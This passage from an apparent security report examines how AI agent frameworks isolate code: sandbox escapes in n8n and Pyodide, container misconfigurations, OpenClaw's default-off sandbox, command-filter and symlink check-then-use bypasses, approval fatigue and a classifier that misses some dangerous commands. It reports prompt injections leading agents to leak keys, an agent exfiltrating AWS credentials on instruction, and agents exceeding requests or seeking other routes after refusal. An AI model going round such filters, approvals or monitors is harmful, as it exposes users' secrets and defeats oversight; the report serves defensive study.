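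An attacker needed an account that could create workflows. In n8n's "internal" mode, Python ran as a subprocess on the main server, so an attacker who escaped the restricted interpreter could take over the whole installation. In "external" mode, which n8n recommends, Python ran in a separate container, and the attacker would have needed a second exploit to get out. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.14, 2.3.5 and 2.4.2.

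Nehorai also escaped from n8n's JavaScript sandbox, which evaluates small expressions that users put in workflow fields. The sandbox replaced dangerous global objects, searched the text for a forbidden property, and passed the syntax tree through three filters. The developers had overlooked "with", an old and discouraged JavaScript statement that can change which object a name refers to. The filters treated a name as an ordinary variable, but when the expression ran, the name referred to a function that turns text into code. This flaw, CVE-2026-1470, scored 9.9, partly because the expressions run in n8n's main process. Versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1 fix it.

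### WebAssembly

A restricted interpreter removes capabilities from a complete programming language, whereas WebAssembly starts with almost none. WebAssembly is a compact format for compiled programs, originally designed for web browsers. A program in this format, called a module, has its own block of memory and can't read or write outside it. The module can calculate, but it can't open a file, contact a server or read an environment variable unless the host program supplies a function for that purpose.

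This removes the module's ambient authority. The developer adds functions to the starting set S one at a time, and the module can reach the host's dangerous functions only through those it was given. The set can be small enough for a person to review. WebAssembly can also run inside an existing application, so it keeps much of the convenience of a restricted interpreter.

The main drawback is limited library support. Many Python libraries contain C code, which someone has to compile for WebAssembly before the library will work. Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, supports popular data-analysis packages such as NumPy and pandas, but less common packages may not have a working version. Programs that need a real file system or start other programs also have problems. Pyodide normally provides an imitation file system in memory.

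Anything that imitates an operating system needs many functions from its host, and these can undo the isolation. Tokarev and Pearl tested seven products that used Pyodide, including smolagents, n8n and the spreadsheet program Grist, and escaped from all seven. Emscripten, the compiler used to build Pyodide, adds a JavaScript layer that connects the WebAssembly module to its host. By default, this layer includes functions that run text as JavaScript outside the module. The products restricted imports or certain Python functions but left ctypes available, as CrewAI had. Python code could use ctypes to call the Emscripten functions and run JavaScript in the host. WebAssembly's memory protection worked as designed, but it does not restrict calls to functions the host makes available.

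The JavaScript program that hosted Pyodide determined what an attacker could do next. Node.js normally lets code use every file, key and network connection available to its process. Deno, a newer alternative, requires the developer to grant each kind of access separately. smolagents used Deno for its optional WebAssembly executor but let it start other programs, because agents needed that permission to run their tools. As a result, escaped code could also start programs. This flaw, CVE-2026-10613, has a severity score of 8.3.

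Users had good reason to think this executor was safe. JFrog had suggested it in 2025 as a replacement for the local executor, and Hugging Face had described its isolation as strong. Hugging Face removed it in May 2026. The PyPI page for *smolagents* 1.26.0 now recommends Docker and the cloud services E2B, Blaxel and Modal as sandboxes.

Other projects responded in different ways:

| Product | What the maintainers did |
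|---|---|
| n8n | Moved Python out of Pyodide to separate runners in October 2025 |
| Grist | Moved its Pyodide worker from Node.js to Deno, with restricted permissions |
| Terrarium, a sandbox from the AI company Cohere | Fixed a separate flaw, then archived the project with the ctypes route still open |
| langchain-sandbox | Archived the project |
| stlite and cibuildwheel | Made no code changes and left isolation to the people who deploy the software |

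n8n's move did not end its problems, since the Python filter that Nehorai bypassed three months later was part of the new runners. Grist's new configuration still let code read environment variables, where many programs keep their keys. In langchain-sandbox, Deno's permission to start programs did not control the tested escape at all, because the call went through Emscripten's imitation of the operating system instead of Deno's own interface.

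Tokarev and Pearl accept that a library can leave isolation to its users if its documentation clearly says so. For products that keep Pyodide, they recommend using an allowlist of modules, removing ctypes where programs don't need it, and stripping unnecessary Emscripten functions from the compiled file. They also recommend running Pyodide in a separate process or container with few permissions, so the operating system still limits the code if it escapes the interpreter.

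## Containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

To open a file, start another program or contact a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Code that escapes a restricted interpreter still has to make system calls, so a sandbox that controls them can limit what the code does. These sandboxes differ in how much of the host's kernel and files the code can reach, and in how inconvenient they are for the person running the agent.

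### From process rules to virtual machines

The lightest method leaves the code on the host as an ordinary process and has the kernel enforce rules on it. On macOS, Seatbelt does this with a profile listing which files and network connections a process may use. Linux divides the job between several features. Seccomp lets a process give up system calls it doesn't need, such as those that open network connections. A seccomp filter can't allow one folder and forbid another, because it can examine only the raw numbers passed with a call, not the file name that one of those numbers points to. Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a process restrict itself to certain folders. Every program that the process starts inherits the restriction and can't lift it.

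Claude Code's sandbox works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, bubblewrap, a tool that gives a process a limited view of the file system. Commands can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and they have no network access by default. On the example laptop, a hostile command could still read the files with the cloud key and the mailbox token, but it couldn't send them anywhere. If it printed them, they would enter the prompt in step 5 of the loop, and a tool outside the sandbox might then send them out. The sandbox covers only shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The agent's file tools run outside it, as do MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

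A container gives a group of processes its own file system, process list and network. Files on the host appear inside only if someone mounts their folder, which makes it available in the container. A command in a container on the example laptop would not find the programmer's home directory or inherit the host's environment variables.

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape, as can a flaw in the software that starts containers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, the program that many container systems use to start containers. The flaw left open a reference to a directory on the host, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files. It was not specific to agents, but any agent sandbox built on an unpatched version of runc had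 it too.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This second kernel is an ordinary program that intercepts the container's system calls and carries out most of them itself. It still needs the host's kernel for some of the work, but through a much smaller set of calls, so an attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then the host kernel. In return, programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and a few don't run at all because gVisor doesn't implement everything in Linux. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai, and each session gets a temporary file system.

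A virtual machine runs its own kernel on emulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. A conventional virtual machine emulates a whole computer and can take many seconds to start. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, emulates only a handful of devices, and its developers report a start-up time of about an eighth of a second.

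| Method | Files | Kernel | Network | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Seatbelt, Landlock, seccomp) | The host's own files, limited by the rules | The host's | The host's connection, unless a rule blocks it | Almost none |
| Container | A separate file system, plus any mounted folders | The host's | A separate network, normally with internet access | Usually under a second |
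| gVisor | As for a container | A second kernel, with limited use of the host's | As for a container, through gVisor's own network code | Close to a container's, with slower system calls afterwards |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A virtual disk | Its own | A virtual network card that the operator connects | About an eighth of a second |

Start-up time is often the smallest drawback of stronger isolation. Anthropic rates the effort of setting up its shell sandbox as minimal on macOS, a prepared development container as medium and a virtual machine as high. Stronger isolation also causes problems after installation. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so the whole product became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and left only code execution inside. Business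 customers also complained that the security software they use to detect attacks on each computer could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but they still cannot monitor activity live.

The ranking from process rules to virtual machines rests mostly on reasoning about how much the code shares with the host, because researchers have rarely measured one method against another. Rashidi sorted 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 on the execution security of agents into 17 categories. Five of the papers propose or evaluate isolation systems. They test their designs against attackers but almost never against one another on a shared benchmark, and they measure different things, so an engineer can't use their results to choose between a container and a virtual machine. One reports that separating an agent's third-party components adds less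 than 30% overhead to most queries. Another measures how quickly its sandbox can return to an earlier state, and a third reports that its design intercepted every high-risk command in its own evaluation.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the choice of isolation technology may matter less than what engineers build around it. The hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor proved dependable, while a network proxy the company wrote itself failed. This is one company's account of its own products, but it fits the public record on agent frameworks, where many keys were exposed without any flaw in the isolation technology.

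### How a working sandbox fails to protect the keys

Suppose the programmer with the four secrets runs the agent's commands in a Docker container. If the container has only the project folder mounted, no network access and no keys passed in, a hostile command can't reach any of the secrets, but the agent can't do much of its work either. Most of the failures below begin when someone changes a setting so that the agent can do that work.

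Sometimes the container isn't running at all. In the restricted-interpreter case, CrewAI fell back to weaker isolation when Docker was unavailable. According to an installation guide published with openskynet, a derivative of OpenClaw, users have to request the sandbox explicitly. If the setup script can't finish preparing it, the script sets the sandbox mode back to "off" to avoid leaving a broken configuration. The agent then works normally, so a programmer who missed the message would believe all four secrets were protected when every command could reach them.

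A programmer who uses the agent on many projects may mount the whole home directory instead of each project's folder. That puts the cloud key and the mailbox token inside the container. Mounting the directory as read-only doesn't protect them, since a thief only needs to read them.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the employee's AWS credentials from the home directory and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so they did not conflict with any other request the model had received. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could read and which network destinations it could reach could have stopped the theft.

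A container with no keys in it can still expose the host's keys if it has access to the Docker socket. Docker runs a background service on the host, usually with administrator rights on Linux, and this service accepts commands through a file called the socket. Developers sometimes mount the socket in an agent's container so that the agent can build and start other containers. Code that can use the socket can also tell the service to create a new container with the host's entire disk mounted. On a Linux laptop with the usual Docker setup, that disk includes the cloud key and the mailbox token, even if the programmer kept the home directory out of the first container.

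OpenClaw's gateway needs the socket to create the sandbox containers in which tools run. A user who runs the gateway itself in a container must therefore give that container the socket, and a fault in the gateway could then still expose the host. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns users not to mount the socket in the containers where the agent's commands run.

Docker normally gives a container internet access, so hostile code can send out any key it finds. Cutting off the network would stop this, but the command in the running example has to download an issue from GitHub. The programmer could allow connections only to GitHub, but code with the GitHub token could still publish the contents of the project folder in a public repository.

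NemoClaw, which NVIDIA designed for safety, has the same limit. It runs OpenClaw inside an always-on sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), it restricts file writes to two folders, blocks network destinations that aren't on a list, and asks the operator about each new one. TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company Lasso found prompt injection could still make the agent leak data or rewrite its own instructions. The sandbox is meant to protect the host computer, but an agent can misuse the data and connections it already has without escaping.

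Programmers often pass keys into a container as environment variables. Docker doesn't copy the host's variables, so if the agent needs a GitHub token to change code in a repository, the programmer has to pass it in. Every command in the container can then read it. OpenClaw users can pass in keys for skills this way, and according to its documentation, anyone who can control Docker on the host can read them from the container's settings.

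If the programmer puts the whole framework in a container, the model API key has to go in too, because the framework needs it for every call to the model. The same is true of a virtual machine. As OpenClaw points out in a comparison with rival agents, running the whole framework in a virtual machine isolates it from the host but doesn't separate its parts from each other, so the agent's commands still run next to its keys.

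An early example of a faulty mount is Auto-GPT, which the security company Positive Security examined in 2023. Users could download its source code and start it with Docker Compose, a tool that sets up containers from a configuration file. That file was itself mounted in the container, and code inside could change it. The attack could begin when a user asked the agent to summarise a hostile web page. Injected instructions would lead the agent to run code that rewrote the file. When the user next started Auto-GPT, Docker would follow the attacker's configuration and give the code control of the host. The delay resembles the later Semantic Kernel case, in which a script was left in the Windows Startup folder. Version 0.4.3 of Auto-GPT fixed the fault, CVE-2023-37273.

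Mistakes of this kind no longer require a skilled attacker, since capable models can now find and exploit some misconfigured containers themselves.

### OpenClaw's sandbox settings

OpenClaw's sandbox has three modes. "Off" is the default, and "all" sandboxes the tools for every conversation. "Non-main" exempts the user's main conversation but covers group chats and other channels. This mode limits what a stranger can do by messaging the agent, but it doesn't help when the user, in the main conversation, asks the agent to read an email or a GitHub issue that a stranger wrote.

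Once a user turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, its settings are strict. The sandbox uses Docker by default, and its containers start with no network access, a read-only system and none of the kernel privileges that Docker normally grants. Tools work in a separate folder instead of the user's workspace. OpenClaw also blocks mounts of the Docker socket and common credential folders, such as those for AWS and SSH. If Docker's standard sandbox image (the template for the container) is missing, OpenClaw stops with an error instead of running the command on the host.

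On the example laptop, these settings would keep all four secrets away from a hostile shell command, but they would also make the programmer's request fail. The command could not download the issue without a network, and the agent could not read the project it was supposed to fix. Installing an extra package would fail too, because there is no network, the system is read-only and the commands don't run as an administrator. The standard image also lacks Node.js, which some skills need. The programmer would have to relax several settings, and each change would bring back some of the exposure.

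The gateway stays on the host in every mode, and a setting for "elevated" tools lets approved commands run there too. The documentation describes the sandbox as an imperfect boundary that limits the damage "when the model does something dumb".

OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, left the sandbox off by default. The project's security overview, which the maintainers had checked against the source code three days earlier, still lists it that way. According to the release announcement, the team simplified or removed much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup, so that new users can reach a first conversation sooner and finish the setup by talking to the agent. A new user can therefore have a working agent with shell access before coming across any sandbox setting.

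The Register criticised this combination in a review the next day. The reviewer found that 2.0 would help more people get OpenClaw running but would not give them security by default. The reviewer also noted that the new shared sessions, in which several people work with one agent, have no network or file-system security boundaries. OpenClaw's documentation likewise describes roles and session ownership only as guardrails for people who work together.

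The sandbox still seems to have been off by default in the autumn. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a user's test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in security audit flagged the combination of a disabled sandbox and web access as critical. The summary in OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*, released the next month, mentions skill discovery, backups and app changes, but no new sandbox default.

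### The dispute over the default

ClawBeat called the result of this test a critical vulnerability. Under the maintainers' rules it isn't one, because the sandbox was off.

OpenClaw's maintainers have a practical reason to insist on this distinction. In an account of its security work, OpenClaw counted 109 reports that GitHub listed as critical. The maintainers had published 14 as real vulnerabilities and closed 95 as invalid. They summarise one common complaint as "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE". People install OpenClaw to run commands, and reports that it does so take up time the maintainers could spend on real faults.

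They can also argue that only the operator knows how much isolation an installation needs. An agent on a spare computer with no valuable keys may need no sandbox, while the same agent on the example laptop clearly does. If the sandbox were on by default, many ordinary tasks would fail until users loosened it, and users who don't understand the settings might loosen it too much. A sandbox also wouldn't stop every kind of harm. One around shell commands would not have protected Summer Yue's email, because the agent had permission to use the mailbox. The rival Hermes agent also leaves the main boundary to the operating system, and its security policy describes that boundary as the only one that holds against a hostile model.

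Critics reply that users can't make this decision well. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's documentation covers security and that the project tries to keep users alert, but he doubted that most average users would fully understand the problems. A person who doesn't know what a container is will probably keep the default, even if the documentation explains the alternative clearly. One of OpenClaw's maintainers, known as Shadow, warned in January 2026 that the program was far too dangerous for people who couldn't use a command line, but version 2.0 made it much easier for those people to install.

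Anthropic relies partly on approval prompts in Claude Code because most of its users are developers, who can judge a shell command. It designed Claude Cowork for office workers, so it decided that the isolation boundary there had to be always on.

A sandbox can also save users work, which weakens the usability argument against it. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% after Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox, because the agent could act freely within its limits. The comparison with OpenClaw is imperfect because a coding agent can do much of its work in one folder, while a personal assistant needs mail, messages and files from all over the computer. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users routinely had to choose between full access and constant interruption. The researchers proposed a middle option, a file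 system that holds an agent's changes temporarily so that someone can correct them before they become permanent.

It is hard to determine how many OpenClaw users leave the sandbox off, which is the default. By default, an installation sends the OpenClaw Foundation only a check for new versions, so the maintainers can't count how many people have turned the sandbox on. This is good for privacy, but it means the critics' central assumption, though plausible, hasn't been measured.

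NanoClaw, a smaller open-source alternative, always runs its agents in containers, so users can't expose the whole computer just by leaving a setting unchanged. They still decide which folders to mount and which accounts to connect, and mounting the home directory is as dangerous as in any other container. VentureBeat suggested in its review of OpenClaw 2.0 that NanoClaw might suit organisations that want a narrower security boundary, and noted that it has less code open to attack.

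OpenClaw's maintainers make operators responsible for isolation, which an organisation can also provide for its users. United Nations University built a platform that gives each user a separate workspace, with OpenClaw inside a hardened container. It is meant for settings such as university courses and hackathons, where an organiser might need 200 workspaces for a weekend and can't expect every participant to configure one. In these settings, the operator is an IT department, which can reasonably take on that responsibility.

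A person running OpenClaw at home is both the operator and the inexperienced user. The maintainers are right to reject a bug report that only observes that commands run on the host, but that doesn't make "off" the right default for sandboxing. Their case for it was stronger when installing OpenClaw required some technical skill. The 2.0 security overview tells people who run it for themselves that "the defaults are tuned for you and none of this requires action". That is poor advice for someone with a cloud key and a mailbox token in the home directory.

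## Command filters, path checks and approval prompts

Many agents run their tools directly on the host, so their users depend on checks in the framework. A command filter compares each command with a list before the framework runs it. A path check tests whether a file is inside the workspace, the folder where the agent is supposed to work. An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer. Sandboxed installations need these checks too, because code on the host still copies files into and out of the sandbox and may run some commands outside it.

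Each check examines a description of an action, such as the text of a command, the name of a file or a line on the screen. The operating system then carries out the action. If the action differs from its description, the check can work as its programmer intended and still allow a credential to leak.

### Commands that change after the filter approves them

A denylist names the commands an agent may not run, and an allowlist names the ones it may. Denylists interrupt the user less, but most of them are easy to get around. Rashidi describes a project that collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub and used a language model to look for bypasses. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. The security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents and found that an attacker could bypass the command filters in ten of them, according to SC Media's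 *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

OpenClaw has an allowlist mode that can require approval for any command not on the list. A few small text-processing programs, which OpenClaw calls "safe bins", can run in this mode without being on the list. They include head, which prints the first lines of a text, and wc, which counts words. These programs are harmless as long as they only process text that another program sends them. But if head receives a file name, it prints the first lines of that file, so OpenClaw checks that the arguments contain no file names.

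The shell complicates this check because it rewrites a command before running it. It replaces a wildcard with the names of matching files, and a variable's name with the variable's value. Programmers call this expansion. Let c be the text of a command and E(c) the command after expansion. The filter tests c, but the computer runs E(c), so the filter is sound only if

safe(c) ⇒ safe(E(c))

for every command it approves. This is hard to guarantee, because E(c) depends on which files exist and what the variables contain at that moment, and neither appears in the text of c.

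GitLab's *CVE-2026-28463* (February 2026) describes this fault in OpenClaw. OpenClaw checked a command's arguments, then passed the command to a real shell, which expanded them. An argument that didn't look like a file name could become one after the check, and a safe program would then print the file without an approval prompt. On the example laptop, that could be the file with the cloud key.

The most reliable remedy is to run programs without a shell. An operating system can start a program from a list that contains the program's name followed by each argument as a separate item, without expanding any of them. But agents often need shell features, such as pipes that send one program's output to another. OpenClaw therefore still uses a shell but makes it treat the arguments of safe programs as literal text, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*. It also rejects several kinds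 of expansion elsewhere in a command.

The fault returned in July in the commands that OpenClaw can pass to "nodes", which are other devices paired with the gateway. GitLab's *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) describes how a value that looked like one argument could expand on a node into several words, one of which the program would treat as a file. The security company Trail of Bits has found similar mismatches in an audit.

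A list of arguments doesn't solve every problem, because some programs can start other programs. For example, `sort` has an option that names a program to compress its temporary files. If an operator had added `sort` to OpenClaw's safe programs, which isn't the default, a command could use this option to run a program that should have needed approval. OSV's *GHSA-vmqr-rc7x-3446* (2026) lists this flaw as CVE-2026-22169, with a severity score of 6.4 and a fix in version 2026.2.22.

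That version still had a gap. According to OSV's *GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78* (2026), OpenClaw checked options for exact matches with its forbidden list and accepted some unrecognised ones. Because sort accepts more than one spelling of an option, a command could still use the forbidden one. The follow-up flaw scored 8.8, although it also required the operator to have added sort. Version 2026.2.23 fixed it.

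OpenClaw now rejects unknown options for its safe programs. It also never treats awk, sed or jq as safe, because they include small programming languages and checking their arguments cannot confine them to harmless text processing. An operator can still add them to the ordinary allowlist, but an entry there normally approves a program with any arguments, so an entry for Python approves any Python code.

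### Files that change after the path check

A path check first works out where a file really is. It then compares that location with the workspace and rejects anything outside. The result is correct at the moment of the check, but the framework opens the file slightly later. A check-then-use gap is a fault in which what the program checks differs from what it later acts on. Security researchers also call it TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". It can occur in a program that reads an ordinary report:

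1. The agent asks to read summary.txt in the workspace.
2. The framework works out the file's full location and confirms that it lies inside the workspace.
3. Before the framework opens the file, another program replaces summary.txt with a symbolic link of the same name. A symbolic link is an entry in the file system that redirects to another location, here a file outside the workspace.
4. The framework opens summary.txt by name, and the operating system follows the link.
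5. The framework returns the contents of the outside file.

The framework checked a name, and by step 4 that name referred to a different file. The interval between the check and step 4 may last only a fraction of a second, but code already running in the workspace can repeat the swap until the timing works.

A faster check shortens the gap but does not close it. A better method is to open the file first. The operating system then gives the framework a handle, a reference that stays tied to the opened file even if another program changes what the name points to. The framework checks the opened file's location and reads from the handle only if that location is inside the workspace.

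File writes are harder to protect, because opening a file for writing can create or empty it before any check runs. OpenClaw's sandbox code wrote new data to a temporary file, then moved it to its destination. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (March 2026) reported that the code checked the destination but did not tie the temporary file to a verified folder. If someone redirected the folder at the right moment, the temporary file could end up outside the area the sandbox was allowed to write to.

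Approvals can have the same kind of gap. When a user first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Versions before 1.0.111 could run the project's code before the user answered. Versions before 2.0.65 could let a hostile repository extract data, including Anthropic API keys, in the same interval. Rashidi groups both flaws with check-then-use gaps, but they were simpler to exploit than the file example because the action came before the check, so the attacker didn't need precise timing.

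### Claw Chain

On 22 April 2026, the data-security company Cyera privately reported four flaws to OpenClaw's maintainers and later named them Claw Chain. Two were check-then-use gaps in the code that moves files between OpenClaw and OpenShell, one of the sandbox systems OpenClaw can use. The other two were a gap in the command allowlist and a faulty check of who was giving instructions. The descriptions and scores below come from Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*.

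The read flaw, CVE-2026-44113 (CVSS 7.7), worked like the example with summary.txt. Code inside the sandbox could replace a checked file with a symbolic link, and OpenClaw would return a file from elsewhere on the host. The maintainers fixed this by making OpenClaw open the file before checking it. According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw now opens files without following symbolic links, where the operating system supports this, and checks the opened handle before returning any data. On systems that can't report an open file's location, OpenClaw checks the folders above it one by one.

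The write flaw, CVE-2026-44112 (CVSS 9.6), let an attacker redirect a write outside the sandbox's folder. The attacker could use this to change OpenClaw's configuration or leave a script on the host to regain access later. According to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), the repaired version checks the real destination, rejects unsafe links in the path, and writes through functions confined to the permitted folder.

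CVE-2026-44118 (CVSS 7.8) was in a local interface through which programs on the same machine call OpenClaw's tools. OpenClaw correctly checked that a program had a valid token, but then decided whether the program acted for the owner by reading a label that the program had attached to its request. Any program with a valid token could therefore claim to be the owner, change the gateway's security settings and schedule tasks. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the advisory, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens to owners and non-owners and ignores the label.

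The allowlist flaw, CVE-2026-44115 (CVSS 8.8), also arose because the shell expanded text after the filter had checked it. A heredoc is a block of text inside a command that the shell passes to a program as input. Depending on how the command marks the block, the shell may replace variable names in it with their values. OpenClaw's filter did not account for this, so an approved command that appeared to handle fixed text could print an API key from the environment. According to GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), the filter now rejects blocks that the shell would expand but still allows literal text.

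An attacker would first get code running inside the OpenShell sandbox, for example through a prompt injection or a malicious plugin. The attacker could then use three of the flaws independently: one to read files on the host, one to claim the owner's authority and one to write a backdoor. The attacker could also steal keys through the allowlist flaw, but only in installations that used allowlist mode. On the example laptop, the read flaw could expose the files with the cloud key and the mailbox token, and the allowlist flaw could expose the two keys in environment variables.

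The maintainers published their advisories and merged the fixes within a day of the report. All four fixes are in version 2026.4.22. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) advises operators to install the update and replace every key that OpenClaw's processes could reach, since an update can't recover a stolen key.

Cyera also cited about 65,000 publicly reachable OpenClaw servers found through the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 through another, ZoomEye. These numbers don't show how many installations were vulnerable to Claw Chain, because neither the OpenShell sandbox nor allowlist mode is the default, and a public address doesn't by itself let an attacker run code inside the sandbox.

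The severity of the write flaw is also uncertain. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) gives the same 9.6 score as Cyera, The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Flaws* (2026) lists both 9.6 and 6.3, and GitHub rates it 5.3. GitHub assumed that the timing makes the attack difficult and that the direct damage is limited to changing data. This is fair for the write alone, but a changed configuration file can lead to much greater damage.

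The local interface needed another fix that summer. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53818* (2026) describes how a caller who was not the owner could still bypass the rules for owner-only tools and any checks meant to run before a tool call.

### How often people read approval prompts

An approval prompt relies on the user to catch what the filters miss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

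Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of approval prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

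The testers were not working on their own computers, so they risked less than a developer with real keys would. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the result to support a product that replaces these prompts, but the study's design alone seems unlikely to explain such a low rate.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is only weak evidence that they aren't paying attention, since most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, but may do so because they'd prefer a different solution.

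Two smaller studies had similar results. Before its experiment, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people about their habits. Three said they read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), the study of 290 misuse reports that Rashidi summarised, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information to judge the action, with some reports involving both. Since these were all reports of something going wrong, they can't show how often approvals fail in general.

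If a user grants a permanent permission without paying attention, it continues to apply to later commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed Python or Node.js, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

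Even users who read approval prompts carefully have trouble judging commands, because most prompts show very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the usual prompt shows only the raw command on a single line. If the command runs a project's setup script, the user sees the script's name but not its code. File edits often come with a preview of the changes, which makes them much easier to judge.

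### What an approval can cover

Approval also has a check-then-use gap, which can be much longer than the one in a file check. A pending approval in OpenClaw lasts 30 minutes by default, and during that time another program could replace the script or program the user is being asked to approve. OpenClaw therefore ties each approval to the exact command, folder and environment, and checks before launch that the programs involved are still the same. For a script, it tries to record the contents of one specific file. If it can't identify that file, it refuses to run the command.

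On paired devices, OpenClaw may still not detect that someone replaced a program while a command was awaiting approval, if the command starts that program from inside a shell. The documentation recommends a sandbox or a separate machine for commands that OpenClaw can't tie to a single file. Docker Sandboxes, a product for isolating agents, had a more basic problem, in which an approval record went unread.

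*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a stricter form of this idea, in which each approval covers only one precisely described effect. Simulated users completed all 97 harmless tasks in a benchmark, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. But two attacks worked under every design because the rules allowed the actions without asking the user. In one, the agent split a large payment into small ones, none of which needed approval. A limit on the total amount stopped this attack completely.

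Fewer prompts can still be better if the permissions are narrow. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system in which "Always Allow" covers only a certain kind of action, such as access to files in one folder. Participants granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts, where "Always Allow" approved every use of a tool. With ConLeash, they could avoid repeated prompts without giving the agent unrestricted use of the tool.

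A user may also approve each action and still dislike the result. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that agents sometimes did more than they had been asked to do without leaving the permitted workspace. When a user refuses an action, agents also tend to look for another way to reach the same goal, which is useful only if the user objected to the method and not the goal.

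Anthropic has moved many of these decisions from the user to a classifier, a model that checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This "auto mode" became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

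The classifier still missed 11% of those commands. In a separate test with deliberately hostile actions, it missed 7% even after Anthropic had improved it. It also stopped every prompt injection in an outside evaluation, but the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Claude models running with no permission checks, so this result is weak evidence that the classifier works. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

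Classifiers and approval prompts reduce mistakes, but neither limits what a command can do once it runs. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, not as a boundary between users. If the programmer with four secrets approves a hostile setup script after an afternoon of approving prompts, only isolation can still keep the script from reaching those secrets.

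## Control interfaces that accept commands from the network

Command filters and approval prompts check what the model proposes, but most agent frameworks can also receive commands without the model, through a bundled web server. A web page or phone app uses this server to change settings, upload files and start tasks. The server has many endpoints, or addresses that each perform one operation, and some of those operations run code.

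A server that accepts commands from the network needs authentication, which confirms the sender's identity, usually with a password or a token, and authorization, which determines what that sender may do. If an endpoint that runs code lacks these checks, anyone who can connect to it has remote code execution. The attacker doesn't need a prompt injection, and a better-trained model wouldn't prevent the attack, because the request never passes through a model.

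### Langflow's code checker

Users of Langflow, the visual builder, can edit the Python code behind each box in a flow, and the server runs that code without a sandbox. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025) calls this "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone with a login. Sunkavally found several Langflow CVEs from 2024 questionable because they seemed to assume that the attacker had already logged in or that the operator had turned logins off. Sunkavally's team at the security company Horizon3 wanted to know what an attacker could do without logging in when logins were on.

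Within a few minutes of opening the source code, they noticed an endpoint that checked whether a piece of Python was valid. It didn't require a login, and it worked in four steps:

1. It parsed the code into a syntax tree.
2. It picked out the import statements and the function definitions.
3. It loaded each imported module to confirm that the module existed.
4. It compiled each function definition and ran the definition with exec.

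The fourth step looks harmless because defining a function in Python doesn't run its body, so a hostile body would never have run during the check.

However, two other parts of a function definition run immediately. One is a parameter's default value, which Python uses when the caller doesn't supply a value. If a definition begins `def greet(name=choose_name())`, Python calls `choose_name` while it defines `greet` and stores the result. The other is a decorator, an expression on the line above the definition that modifies the new function. Web developers often use decorators to require a login for a page. Python must evaluate the expression before modifying the function, so any code in it also runs at definition time. The endpoint therefore executed part of the code it was supposed to check.

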